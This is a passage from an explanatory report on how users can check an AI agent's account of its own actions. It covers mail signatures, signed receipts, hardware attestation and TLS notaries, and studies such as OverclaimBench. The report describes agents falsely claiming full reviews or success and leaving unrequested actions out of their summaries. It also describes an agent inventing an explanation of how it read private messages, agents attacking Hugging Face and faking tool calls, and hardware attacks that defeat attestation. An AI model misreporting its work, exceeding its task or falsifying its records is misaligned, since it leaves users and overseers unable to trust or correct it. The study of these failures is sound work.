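A planned successor would fix part of this. *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026) proposes that mail systems sign the delivery addresses and the time as well. Systems that forward the message would add their own signatures, forming a chain from the sender to the recipient. The draft forbids listing a blind-copied address in anyone else's copy, so the agency's copy still wouldn't show the third person, but that person's own copy would. The November 1, 2026 version is still a working draft at the IETF.

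Ana should check the signature soon. Crocker and colleagues say that archiving messages is not a goal of DKIM, and a mail service may withdraw its public key at any time. She could save the key with the email, but a court would have to accept that it was the key the service had published. The agency's mail service may have checked the signature on arrival and written the result into the header. That result stays in the header after the key is withdrawn, but it is only as reliable as the service that wrote it. A failed check proves little, because mail systems sometimes change a message in transit in ways that break the signature.

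### Encrypted chats and phone calls

In an end-to-end encrypted chat, such as one on Signal or WhatsApp, only the participants' devices hold readable messages. The company that runs the service may know when two accounts were in contact, but it can't confirm what they wrote. If Ana's agent had sent the lease by chat, the evidence would be on the agency's phone and the devices linked to Ana's account, possibly including the agent's computer. Either side could delete its copy, and many apps can delete messages automatically after a set time.

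The agency's copy would also be weaker evidence than a signed email. Signal's protocol authenticates one-to-one messages with keys that both devices share, so the recipient can be confident about who sent a message but could also have created the same authentication code alone. The design is meant to keep people from proving to outsiders what someone told them in private.

A phone call leaves even less evidence. Phone companies normally keep the numbers, time and length of a call for billing, but what was said is kept only if somebody records it. An agent that makes calls will often turn the speech into text, so the provider may have the only transcript. If the agent calls from one of the provider's numbers, the call won't appear on Ana's phone bill, though the other person's phone company should have a record of it.

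### When one company runs the agent and the mailbox

Google offers an AI assistant and Gmail, Microsoft offers Copilot and Outlook, and Meta makes Muse and owns WhatsApp. If one company ran both Ana's agent and her mailbox, the recipients' copies would be her only outside records.

The same company would also hold the DKIM key. The agency's signed copy would still be strong evidence against the company, because it would show that the company's mail service had signed an email missing from its activity log. A signature would be much weaker evidence in the company's favor, since the company could sign a message that Ana's account had never sent.

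Encryption stops Meta from reading a WhatsApp chat between two people, but if a Meta agent took part in the chat, Meta's software would have to process the text.

### Sello's signed receipts

DKIM covers only email and wasn't designed for checking on agents. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a more general protocol called Sello. Each service that an agent calls signs a receipt stating what it received and makes the receipt available to the agent's owner.

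Suppose Ana's mail service supported Sello. Ana would first create a pair of encryption keys and keep the private one. When she connected the agent to her mailbox, the authorization server would put her public key into the agent's token, the signed credential that the agent presents with each request. The agent couldn't substitute another key without breaking the token's signature. When it forwarded the lease on Monday, the mail service would do the following:

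1. It checks the token and takes Ana's public key from it.
2. It sends the email, or refuses to.
3. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, the outcome, and hashes of the request and the response.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only Ana can read it.
5. It signs the encrypted receipt with its own private key.
6. It publishes the result in a public log, built as a Merkle tree and co-signed by witnesses, and gets back an inclusion proof.

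The unencrypted part of each receipt contains a hash of the token, which works as a reference number. Ana's software would use it to collect her receipts:

1. It hashes the token and asks each log for receipts with that hash.
2. It confirms that each receipt names the log it came from, and checks the inclusion proof.
3. It looks up the mail service's public key in a registry and checks the signature.
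4. It decrypts the receipt with Ana's private key.

On Friday, Ana would find receipts for two sent emails. If the provider's log listed only one, she would know something was missing. She could also find receipts for reading and archiving the thread, because the agent needs the mail service for those actions too. Recipients' copies can't confirm the reading or archiving.

The receipt, like an entry in Sharif's log format, contains only a hash of the request, so it wouldn't necessarily show where the second email went. But Sello lets a service add its own fields, and the obvious one for an email service to add would be the recipient's address.

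Receipts take little storage or computing time. A signed and encrypted receipt takes up 467 bytes. On a laptop, Figuera measured a median of about 0.45 milliseconds to create one and 0.28 milliseconds to verify one. At the speed he measured for batches, checking 100,000 receipts would take about 32 seconds. He used a simulated log on the same computer, so these figures leave out the time needed to reach a real log. A service could answer the agent first and send its receipts to the log afterward.

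Sello also limits the damage from a stolen signing key. A thief could put any time on a forged receipt, but couldn't change the time the log added it. Ana's software therefore checks whether the service had revoked the key before the log added the receipt.

### What Sello misses

If an agent acts without calling a participating service, there is no receipt. For example, if Ana's provider had kept its own copy of the lease and sent it from its own mail server, her mail service would not have signed a receipt.

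A service could also collude with the provider and issue false receipts. Figuera's defense is to compare receipts from several services involved in the same action, but only one service involved in forwarding the lease would issue receipts to Ana. If the provider ran that service, a receipt would add almost no evidence beyond the provider's own log.

The log's operator could withhold search results. If it returned ten receipts when twenty existed, all ten would pass every check. Figuera suggests that the log could sign a statement that its answer is complete, owners could download the whole log, or services could publish each receipt in several logs. The first version of Sello doesn't guarantee complete results. Rekor, the public log it uses, may not support searches by token hash without extra software.

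Ana may have trouble searching for receipts because she needs the exact token. Today, mail services normally give tokens to the agent's provider rather than to the user, and often replace them. If the provider didn't pass on a token, Ana couldn't find any of the receipts linked to it.

The biggest problem is that, according to Figuera, no service issues these receipts in 2026 and none has a reason to start. He thinks this could change if regulators required receipts, if payment systems settled only transactions that had them, or if customers paid more for services that issued them. Regulation seems the most plausible route for email, because many people pay nothing for their mailbox and sending a message involves no payment.

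### Other receipt schemes

Figuera compares Sello with seven other schemes. In most of them, the agent's platform or a gateway run by its operator signs the receipts, so Ana would still depend on her provider. Signet is the closest to Sello, but it lacks a public log. In his comparison table, Figuera doesn't credit Signet with signatures by the receiving service. That seems too harsh, because he writes elsewhere in the paper that services have signed response receipts since Signet's version 0.4.

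*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a harness that signs a receipt for every tool call with a key the model can't reach. If the model claims to have searched Ana's mailbox and cites a receipt that doesn't exist, the harness can detect that the claim is false. This guards against claims the model makes up, but not against a harness that signs false receipts.

*InterSAGE* (2026) keeps the signing key in a kernel, a protected layer beneath the agent's application. The paper treats a valid signature as proof that the named agent performed the action, unless someone compromised the kernel. If Ana's provider ran the kernel, that exception would cover the case she was worried about.

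The receipts in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) would be the most informative for her. They must record the user, the tool and its parameters, the outcome, and anyone who approved the action and when. The system must also issue receipts for refused actions, which SWE-agent failed to save in the *Hearsay* tests. However, the system that controls the agent writes these receipts, so they are independent only if somebody other than the provider runs it.

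### Remote attestation

Secure hardware leaves the log with the provider but proves which software wrote it. The software runs in a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from its administrator. When a program starts there, the hardware computes a hash of its code, called a measurement. It can then sign a statement that contains the measurement and data supplied by the program. Anyone with the program's source code can work out the expected measurement and compare it with the signed one. This process is called remote attestation.

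If Ana's provider published its harness and ran it with attestation, she or an expert could confirm that Monday's harness was the published one, with no hidden instruction to leave out certain emails. Attestation would not correct unintentional errors. For example, SWE-agent's code is public, but an attested copy would still lose the same tool calls.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, tested attestation as a way to prove that a particular guardrail, a program that checks an agent's output, had run before the user received an answer. They ran the guardrail and OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in secure hardware at Amazon Web Services, which signed a statement covering the guardrail's code and a hash of the question and answer. In simulated attacks, the check detected all 10 changes to the code, all 100 altered statements and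 all 100 altered answers.

Producing answers and running the guardrails took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary machine. Each attestation took about a tenth of a second to create and 5 milliseconds to verify. The price of the machine rose from about 1 cent an hour to 19 cents, because the whole program had to fit in memory. Running an agent all day would therefore cost over $4 more, which is a lot for a consumer product unless many users shared a machine.

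Jin and colleagues warn that proving a guardrail ran does not prove safety. One of their guardrails missed 46% of the unsafe examples, and a developer could study the public code to find ways around it. The measured program must also stop the agent from running its own commands inside the protected area. An attested harness would need the same protection, or Ana's agent might interfere with the log.

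*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that comes closer to what Ana needs. Omega runs many agents in one protected virtual machine. Every outside action goes through a controller that the agents can't alter, and Omega records the actions in a tamper-evident log. Users receive the log with the result of their task and can ask for an attestation.

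Attestation can also cover the model. In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) combines a measurement of the model with a hash of the action's outcome and a fresh random number from the checker. In his test, the checker accepted a valid record and detected a changed model measurement, a reused statement and a forged outcome. He used an emulated chip and a stand-in for the model's measurement, so the test shows that the steps work together but not that real hardware would be secure. Sokolov also stresses that attesting the machine doesn't show that anyone authorized the action, so an attested system could still have sent Ana's lease without her approval.

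### Who can touch the hardware?

Attestation still requires trusting the people with physical access to the machine. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract an attestation key from an Intel system that had passed Intel's checks as fully up to date, and with that key they could sign false attestations for software that had no hardware protection. They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on a recent AMD processor.

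Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks out of scope. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the attack took about 15 minutes, Intel can't fix its memory encryption with an update, and AMD plans no new firmware.

A provider that owns its servers can physically tamper with them, so attestation there offers Ana limited protection from a determined provider. She would be safer if the provider rented its servers from an independent cloud company, but she would then have to trust that company. Jin and colleagues openly rely on Amazon in this way, and Bodea and colleagues exclude physical attacks from what Omega protects against. Some services now verify that a machine is in a known data center, which helps protect against physical tampering by outsiders but not by the data center's owner.

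### Proofs of TLS sessions

An agent normally reaches a mail service through TLS, the protocol that encrypts connections to websites. The harness can save this traffic, but the saved copy can't prove to anyone else what the mail service replied. Both ends of the connection use the same secret keys, so the harness could have forged the replies.

Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, solve this without changes to the mail service by adding a notary to the connection. The harness and the notary encrypt the traffic jointly, so neither can complete the session alone, but only the harness can read the contents. The notary then signs a commitment to the traffic. The harness can later reveal selected parts, such as the recipient's address and the mail service's "202 Accepted", while hiding its login token.

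This would show Ana that her mail service had accepted an email, which the *Hearsay* ledger couldn't establish. She still couldn't tell from it whether the email had arrived.

Grigor and colleagues also tested a proxy, a relay that runs in secure hardware and attests to the traffic passing through it.

| | Notary | Proxy in secure hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time on the first call | About 15% to 80% | About 1% to 20% |
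| Can it read the email? | No | Yes, inside the protected hardware |
| Whom must Ana trust? | The notary and the mail service | The hardware maker, the proxy's software and the mail service |

The measurements covered calls to language models, not to mail services. By the 32nd message, calls through the notary took roughly two to seven times as long as direct calls, because each call repeated the whole conversation so far. Requests to send email don't grow like this, so the first-call figures are probably a better guide to the delay for email.

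Size is a bigger obstacle for Ana's lease. The public notary in the tests allowed 4 KB of outgoing and 16 KB of incoming data per session, and the researchers' own notaries allowed 64 KB each way. A lease saved as a PDF is often larger than 64 KB. Some mail interfaces can forward a stored message by its identifier, which would fit easily, but the proof would then contain the identifier instead of the lease.

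A notary that colluded with the provider could help it forge a proof. Splitting the notary's role among several organizations or running the notary in secure hardware would make this harder. Secure hardware added about 12% to the total time in the tests. The design also doesn't stop a provider from presenting an old proof as a new one.

In *Binding Agent ID* (2025), the agent records its own TLS session and produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. An agent that held the session keys could still invent a reply and prove statements about it, unless a notary or proxy also took part in the connection. *TrustedARI* (2026) finds that when agents reach services through a routing company, existing notary methods would either let that company read the request or require too many computing resources to produce the proofs.

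In all these designs, the provider can choose which proofs to show. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that the provider can suppress or delay results, and that their guarantees cover only what it eventually delivers. Ana's provider could easily prove that the agent had sent her reply to the landlord. But it could hide the forwarded lease by withholding the proof that the agent had sent it, and Ana could not tell that a proof was missing.

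## How accurate are agents' summaries of their own work?

Most people will read only the agent's summary and never ask an email provider for a server log or check a notary's proof, so they depend on the summary being right.

Suppose Ana asks her agent to read all 60 emails from her landlord and list every repair he promised. The agent opens only 40 and writes a list, which could be the same whatever it then tells her about its work. If it tells her it read all 60, it has made a false statement. If it hands over the list without mentioning the other 20, the summary has an omission. If it says it read only 40, it has disclosed the gap, and Ana can tell it to finish.

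An agent overclaims when it says it did work that its own full record shows it did not do. "I read all 60 emails" is an overclaim if the record shows that the agent read fewer. "I've replied to your landlord" is not an overclaim if the agent sent the reply and the email later bounced, because the record shows that the agent sent it.

### OverclaimBench

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measures how often agents overclaim, stay silent or disclose a gap. Its test, OverclaimBench, gives an agent a collection of files to review and asks for a one-page brief that explains how it scoped the review. Three of the five scenarios involve code: a security audit, a review of cloud infrastructure and a decision on whether to release a payments service. The other two are vetting 240 files of mathematical proofs and planning a software team's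 next few weeks of work from 519 documents.

The tasks are long but feasible. Smyth and colleagues didn't break any tools or hide any files, and each collection is short enough for the proprietary models to take in at once. They ran eight proprietary models in their makers' coding tools and four open-weight models in Claude Code. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except for the three code reviews that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs.

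To find out what an agent had read, software listed every line of text that appeared in only one file, then searched the results of the agent's tool calls for those lines. A file counted as touched if at least one of its unique lines turned up, whether the agent had opened the file, searched it or had a subagent read it. Seeing the file's name was not enough. Even by this generous standard, under which one line of a long file was sufficient, the agent left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs.

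A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's final reply and saved report with the list of touched and untouched files. It classified whether the agent had disclosed that some files were untouched, left this out or claimed a full review. If an agent had only skimmed a file but said it had read it, this could not be counted against it. The coverage figures don't depend on the model's judgment, but the division into false claims, omissions and disclosures does.

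Smyth and colleagues call a report of an incomplete review misleading if it claims full coverage or doesn't mention the gap. By this definition, 80.4% of the reports of incomplete reviews were misleading.

| Model | Runs | Incomplete | Disclosed the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a full review | Misleading, as a share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
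| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100 | 60 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 57 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 75 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 40 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 67 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 100 | 82 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
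| GPT-5.6-sol | 100 | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 100 | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |
| All | 1,140 | 774 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 80% |

Models with the same score can mislead in different ways. Claude Fable 5 and Grok-4.6 were misleading about equally often, but Fable nearly always made a false claim, while Grok mostly said nothing about the gap. Only a false claim would give Ana a statement she could quote back to the provider.

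The table also shows that agents' claims of full coverage are unreliable on tasks like these. Agents touched every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in 409, so even if they claimed full coverage in all 366 complete runs, the claim would have been true less than half the time. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

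### What the agents missed

Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four defects in each scenario, such as a backup job that reports success while failing. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of these defects. Those that did not mention a gap missed 42.0%, and those that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2%.

Agents that disclosed a gap did worst, missing 76.8% of defects. Many of these runs came from the proof review, where the defects were especially hard to find. So a false claim doesn't seem to make a review worse in itself. Finding a defect depended mostly on reading the relevant lines. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the evidence and 1.8% when they hadn't. A false claim does harm by removing the user's reason to check. An agent that tells Ana it skipped 20 emails may have missed more promised repairs than one that claims to have read everything,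 but she knows not to rely on its list.

A model sometimes failed to report a defect that it had read. In a separate check, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof and asked it to sign off on it. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form without noticing the change, then approved the proof. It also said that it had checked the argument line by line and that every step was justified, although the faulty step was not. Smyth and colleagues suspect that the model recognized a familiar argument instead of checking the one on the page. Similarly, if the landlord's renewal offer contained an unusual notice period, an agent might give the usual one in its summary.

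### Subagents

Some agents hand parts of a task to subagents, which do the work and report back. In another 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues required agents to use subagents in half the runs and prohibited subagents in the rest.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
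| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading, as a share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

With subagents, misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 across all 600 runs, so a user would be misled less often. The last row doesn't show this because it leaves out how many reviews were incomplete. However, a review that did fall short would be even less likely to carry a warning with subagents. The rise in the last row comes mainly from the Claude models. The GPT models disclosed almost none of their gaps with or without subagents.

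One possible reason is that the main agent lacks information about what its subagents skipped. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes its tests of the model, that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. If Ana's agent gave 30 emails each to two subagents and one of them stopped early, the main agent might mistakenly repeat that subagent's "done" in the final summary.

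### Why agents overclaim

Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations, but they did not test either. During training, a grader who sees a convincing report may reward it without checking the work, and may even give a lower score to a report that admits a gap. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did what they reported. Training would then never have taught them to distinguish finishing a task from saying they had finished it, and the two would differ only on longer tasks.

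OpenAI gave the first kind of explanation for false claims that its earlier model o3 made about its own actions. OpenAI says it reduced such claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after this change, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading. This training apparently doesn't teach a model to admit that it stopped partway through a possible task.

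Agents that expect someone to read their full record may try to influence the record too. Smyth and colleagues note that after OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the evaluator METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Comparing a summary with the full record therefore works only if the agent can't write the record.

### What users complain about

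OverclaimBench shows what agents do in a test, but not how often people run into the problem. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to find cases in which an agent had carried out a task in a way its user didn't expect, and it identified 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts. In 679 of the failures (10.3%), the agent had misreported its own actions. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged despite reporting otherwise.

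Including cases where agents misdescribed their surroundings, tools or sources brings the share to 17.3%. In one such case, an agent told its user "I can't email anyone" although it was connected to Gmail.

These figures are shares of complaints, so they don't mean that agents misreport one task in ten. The sample leans toward communities that discuss coding, and people tend to post about unusual or infuriating experiences. In a check against human labels, 95% of the failures the classifier flagged were correct, but it missed about a third of those that people had identified. The most important bias here is that users can complain only about the false reports they discover. Ana discovered hers only because the letting agency wrote to her.

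Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, mostly software engineers and researchers. Only about half could describe a specific failure without help, but they recognized many more from their own experience when they read short scenarios. How often a failure appeared on Reddit did not correlate with how many participants had experienced it. Participants expected more serious failures to be harder to notice, and they rated false reports of actions as both serious and hard to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure, so this general pattern is more reliable than the figure for any one failure.

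Tang and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real coding sessions instead of complaints. Smyth and colleagues report that, in that study, inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes in which an agent departed from what its developer wanted. This too is a share of problems, not of sessions. It is higher than either Reddit figure, which fits the idea that users overlook false reports, but the comparison is rough because the two studies categorized failures differently.

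### False success

An agent's summary can also be wrong about the result even when the agent's record supports it. Advani (2026) studied "false success", in which an agent says it has completed a task but the system's final state shows that it hasn't. The tests included tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, and AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps. Both are closer to Ana's situation than a code review is, because the agent has to deal with a customer or change something in an account.

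The two measures can give different results. If Ana's agent calls the email tool and misreads an error as a confirmation, the final state shows no sent email, so this is a false success. If the agent reads 40 of 60 emails but still finds every promised repair, the list is correct and the task may count as a success, but "I read all 60" is an overclaim. A user needs both checks to know what the agent did and whether it worked.

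Guo and colleagues (2026) deliberately made tasks impossible, using broken tools, missing files or decoy sources, and found that agents would hide the obstacle and report success. An email agent with a disconnected mailbox would face much the same choice.

AI companies now look for false claims of success by their own models. Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include a score for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors it found in coding traffic. METR has also described agents that made up accomplishments or presented them misleadingly, and it saw more cheating on its hardest tasks.

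### Muse and the journalist's messages

The September 2026 dispute over whether Muse copied a journalist's messages shows what can happen when a user asks an agent to explain what it did. Jason Aten, a columnist for the magazine Inc., had installed Muse on an iPhone and a Mac. According to Centrum.cz's *Metin agent Muse tvrdil, že viděl jen notifikace*, on September 19 the agent sent him an article idea he hadn't requested. The idea came from a private conversation about the new iPhones between him and his podcast co-host in Apple's Messages app. Muse also mentioned a message from his editor about a Monday deadline.

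Aten says he never let Muse read his messages, and TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission* quotes him as remembering that he had "explicitly" chosen not to. When he asked Muse how it knew about the conversation, it answered that it had seen notifications on his Mac and had no access to his chat history. He then found that Muse had a syncing feature switched on, with a marker showing that it had reached row 187,462 of his Messages database, a number too large for a few notifications to explain.

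Meta replied on September 30. Andy Stone, a vice president of communications, said Muse can read message content only if the user grants Full Disk Access, a Mac permission that opens protected files, and turns on the Messages connection in Muse. Meta executive David Singleton said even a bug in Muse couldn't get around these protections, according to NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions*. He also said Muse's explanation about notifications was inaccurate.

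Aten and Meta disagree about whether he gave permission. Aten maintains that Full Disk Access was off and that Muse didn't appear in the Mac's list of apps that had requested it. But they agree that the agent's account of its own behavior was wrong.

Some independent evidence favors Meta. Manton Reece, a Mac developer, added code to his own app to test whether it could read the Messages database, and *Muse privacy and trust* (Reece, 2026) reports that macOS blocked it. When he tried to reach the database through another app that already had access, the Mac displayed a warning that Aten would have noticed. Reece thinks Muse invented its explanation, but he concedes that it is very hard to reconstruct afterwards what went wrong.

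His test covered the database, but an agent can read messages in other ways. In November, Reuters worked with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group, to test whether Muse could read Signal chats. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, which carries the Reuters report, says that Muse could read them. On an Android phone, Muse used its permission to see notifications, and on a Mac it combined screenshots with tools meant for people with disabilities. Apple has since restricted those tools. These methods could explain how an agent without Full Disk Access learns about a conversation, but they don't explain the marker in Aten's database.

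Centrum.cz lists the remaining explanations: a permission Aten gave and forgot, a faulty settings screen, a misinterpreted marker, or a real bug. Nobody has published a forensic examination of his Mac. An entry in Muse's activity log showing when the agent opened the database might have helped, although Meta controls that log too.

### A keyboard sale

In another Muse case from the same month, YouTuber Matt Robb let Muse handle messages about a keyboard he was selling on Facebook Marketplace for 15 Canadian dollars. Muse accepted a low offer, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged an evening pickup. Screenshots described in NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* show that the buyer arrived at about 9:15 pm and received the automatic reply "Yep I'm here!" at 9:27, although Robb was not available. The buyer left eleven minutes later and gave Robb a bad rating.

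Muse then apologized to the buyer in Robb's name and told Robb what had happened. Its account was accurate, detailed and unflattering, and Muse admitted that the automatic reply had made things worse. But Robb got the account after the buyer had left, too late to do anything about the visit.

Robb's own account also needed correcting. He first said he had never approved the arrangement. After he went through the records with Meta's team, he added that he had pressed "Allow Always" when Muse asked to send messages to buyers, according to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*. He had also typed the pickup address into the message template, but he had expected Muse to ask before accepting a particular offer. Meta said it found no breach of his privacy settings.

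Meta employees have seen Muse report purchases that nobody had made and bank balances that weren't theirs, according to internal posts that Reuters reviewed. *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) reports that a member of the Muse team blamed built-in prompts meant to engage users between sessions. Ma writes that the messages were confirmed as hallucinations, but Reuters said it couldn't establish whether the balances were invented or belonged to other people. Employees use different versions of Muse from the public, so the posts don't show how often customers receive such messages.

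### From code review to correspondence

OverclaimBench's results probably apply best to tasks in which an agent must read many emails. Reading 60 emails and listing the promised repairs is much like reading 100 files and listing the faults. Both tasks are tedious, and an agent can write a plausible report after doing only part of either. The benchmark's planning scenario, which has hundreds of short documents, is similar to a crowded inbox.

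The percentages themselves don't apply to Ana's agent. Smyth and colleagues made their scenarios large and complicated partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior. Ana's agent answered the landlord in six steps, and a claim to have sent one email is probably much more reliable than a claim to have read 240 files. The benchmark also didn't include any of Meta's models or GPT-6 Astra, which runs Dots.

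Ana's agent forwarded the lease, which wasn't part of its task, and left this out of its summary. The omissions OverclaimBench counts are different because they concern work that an agent was supposed to do and didn't. The Reddit study comes closer to Ana's case, with 498 complaints about agents that went beyond the task, but it didn't count how many of those agents had told the user. To measure unreported extra actions in email, researchers could give agents a test mailbox and some errands, then count the messages in the recipients' inboxes that were missing from the closing summary.

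Such a test should also record what the agent tells other people. The buyer in Robb's case relied on the reply "Yep I'm here!" as much as Robb relied on Muse's report, and he could not tell whether a person or a program had written that reply. Robb has suggested labeling such replies "Sent By Muse".

Mistakes in correspondence may also take longer to surface. A developer who doubts an agent's review can still read the skipped files the next day. If Ana's agent wrongly said it had replied to the landlord, she would see only that he hadn't written back, and might wait weeks before asking him why.

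## How can a summary be checked against the full record?

Ana could check her agent's summary by reading the full record of Monday's task, which would take a few minutes because the agent took only six steps. But at six log entries a day, she would have about 2,200 after a year, and some agents produce far more.

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is an extreme case. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events recording the attacker's actions. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later timeline from the company that covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. At 30 seconds per action, one person would need about 147 hours, or nearly four working weeks, to read them. Hugging Face had AI agents analyze the log instead, and says they did in hours what would usually take days.

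The outside investigators of the same incident had even more to read. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the researchers could check thoroughly.

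### Three ways to write a summary

The agent can write the summary, a second model can write it from the record, or an ordinary program can count the actions and list them by type. For Ana's task, the results might look like this:

| Writer | What Ana might read | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | "I've replied to your landlord and archived the conversation." | Actions it doesn't mention; work it wrongly believes it did |
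| A second model | "The agent replied to your landlord and sent the agency the paperwork it needed." | Entries it overlooks; signs that an action was unwanted |
| A fixed program | "2 emails sent, 1 attachment, 1 thread archived." | Actions it doesn't recognize; what an email meant; the reason for it |

The agent may be able to explain why it forwarded the lease, but agents often overclaim on long tasks. A second model wouldn't be reporting on its own work, but it can still accept the agent's justification too readily. In one case METR describes, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change to Hugging Face under an innocent-sounding description. The model that reviewed the transcript didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A model reading Ana's record might similarly accept the landlord's remark about the agency as a good reason to send the lease.

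METR's reviewing agents also made plainer mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a figure, and another invented differences between two datasets. METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but no person could have read the material in the time available. A second model may also refuse to review the record. When Hugging Face sent its log to commercial models, their safety filters blocked the attack commands in it, so the company ran an open-weight model on its own computers.

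A fixed program gives the same answer every time it reads the same record, and instructions written in an email can't change which actions it lists. But it finds only what its programmer wrote it to find. If Ana's agent sent the lease by operating Gmail in a web browser, the record might contain only clicks and typing, and a program that counted calls to an email tool would miss the message. The program also has to read the right part of the record. The software that Xia and colleagues examined copied message text but dropped the tool calls, so a count based on its output would have been wrong.

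The program is therefore best suited to listing what the agent sent, and a model to explaining why. The explanation still needs checking.

### A detector for false claims

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied errors in real reports and built a detector for them. They used SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions that developers chose to log publicly. They began with cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported.

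They sorted 339 such claims into four categories. The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fit several. The email examples are invented.

| Category | Share | Example from the coding sessions | Possible equivalent in email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", after the agent sent a change to the wrong copy of a project | "The agency has your lease", after the email bounced |
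| Misreported observations | 13.3% | 14 items reported on a list of 10 | "All 60 emails read", after the agent opened 40 |
| Faulty explanations | 12.4% | A definite cause for silent audio that no test had isolated | "The agency's server is down", after one failed attempt |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | A fix credited to a set of changes that developers had merged before the fix existed | A repair promise credited to the landlord that the agency had made |

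Many of these claims accompanied real work. The agent that reported "Done" had passed 225 tests before it sent its change to the wrong place. So a genuine entry in the record can fail to support the claim that cites it.

Sometimes the record can't settle the matter. Yang and colleagues had the sessions' transcripts but still left out another 56 disputed claims (14% of the claims they collected) because the available records didn't establish what state the work had been in.

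To estimate how common the problem is, they took a separate sample of 435 reports that didn't depend on anyone complaining. They found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or didn't support. This figure is more useful than a share of complaints, but it comes from coding work by developers who had agreed to publish their logs.

The detector, FaithDetector, uses GPT-6 Astra. It reads the report and the record of the work that came before it, then does the following:

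1. It picks out the claims that the record could confirm or contradict.
2. It compares each claim with the record, using the four categories as a guide to likely errors.
3. It labels the claim faithful or unfaithful, and quotes its evidence.

Yang and colleagues compared it with the same model given the same material and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports.

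| | FaithDetector | Single question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims it found | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Faithful claims it wrongly flagged | 2.2% | 4.2% |

The detector still missed about one unfaithful claim in eight. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels could share mistakes with the detector, so the true error rates may be somewhat higher. Some of the false alarms came from strictness. For example, the detector flagged an agent's claim that an installation command had created a file because nobody had checked for the file afterwards. Such strictness might be welcome in email, where a message can be accepted but never delivered.

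However, FaithDetector wouldn't have helped Ana, because it checks the claims in a report, and both claims in her summary were true. To find the forwarded lease, a checker also has to go through the record and check whether the summary mentions each outgoing message.

### Signals inside the model

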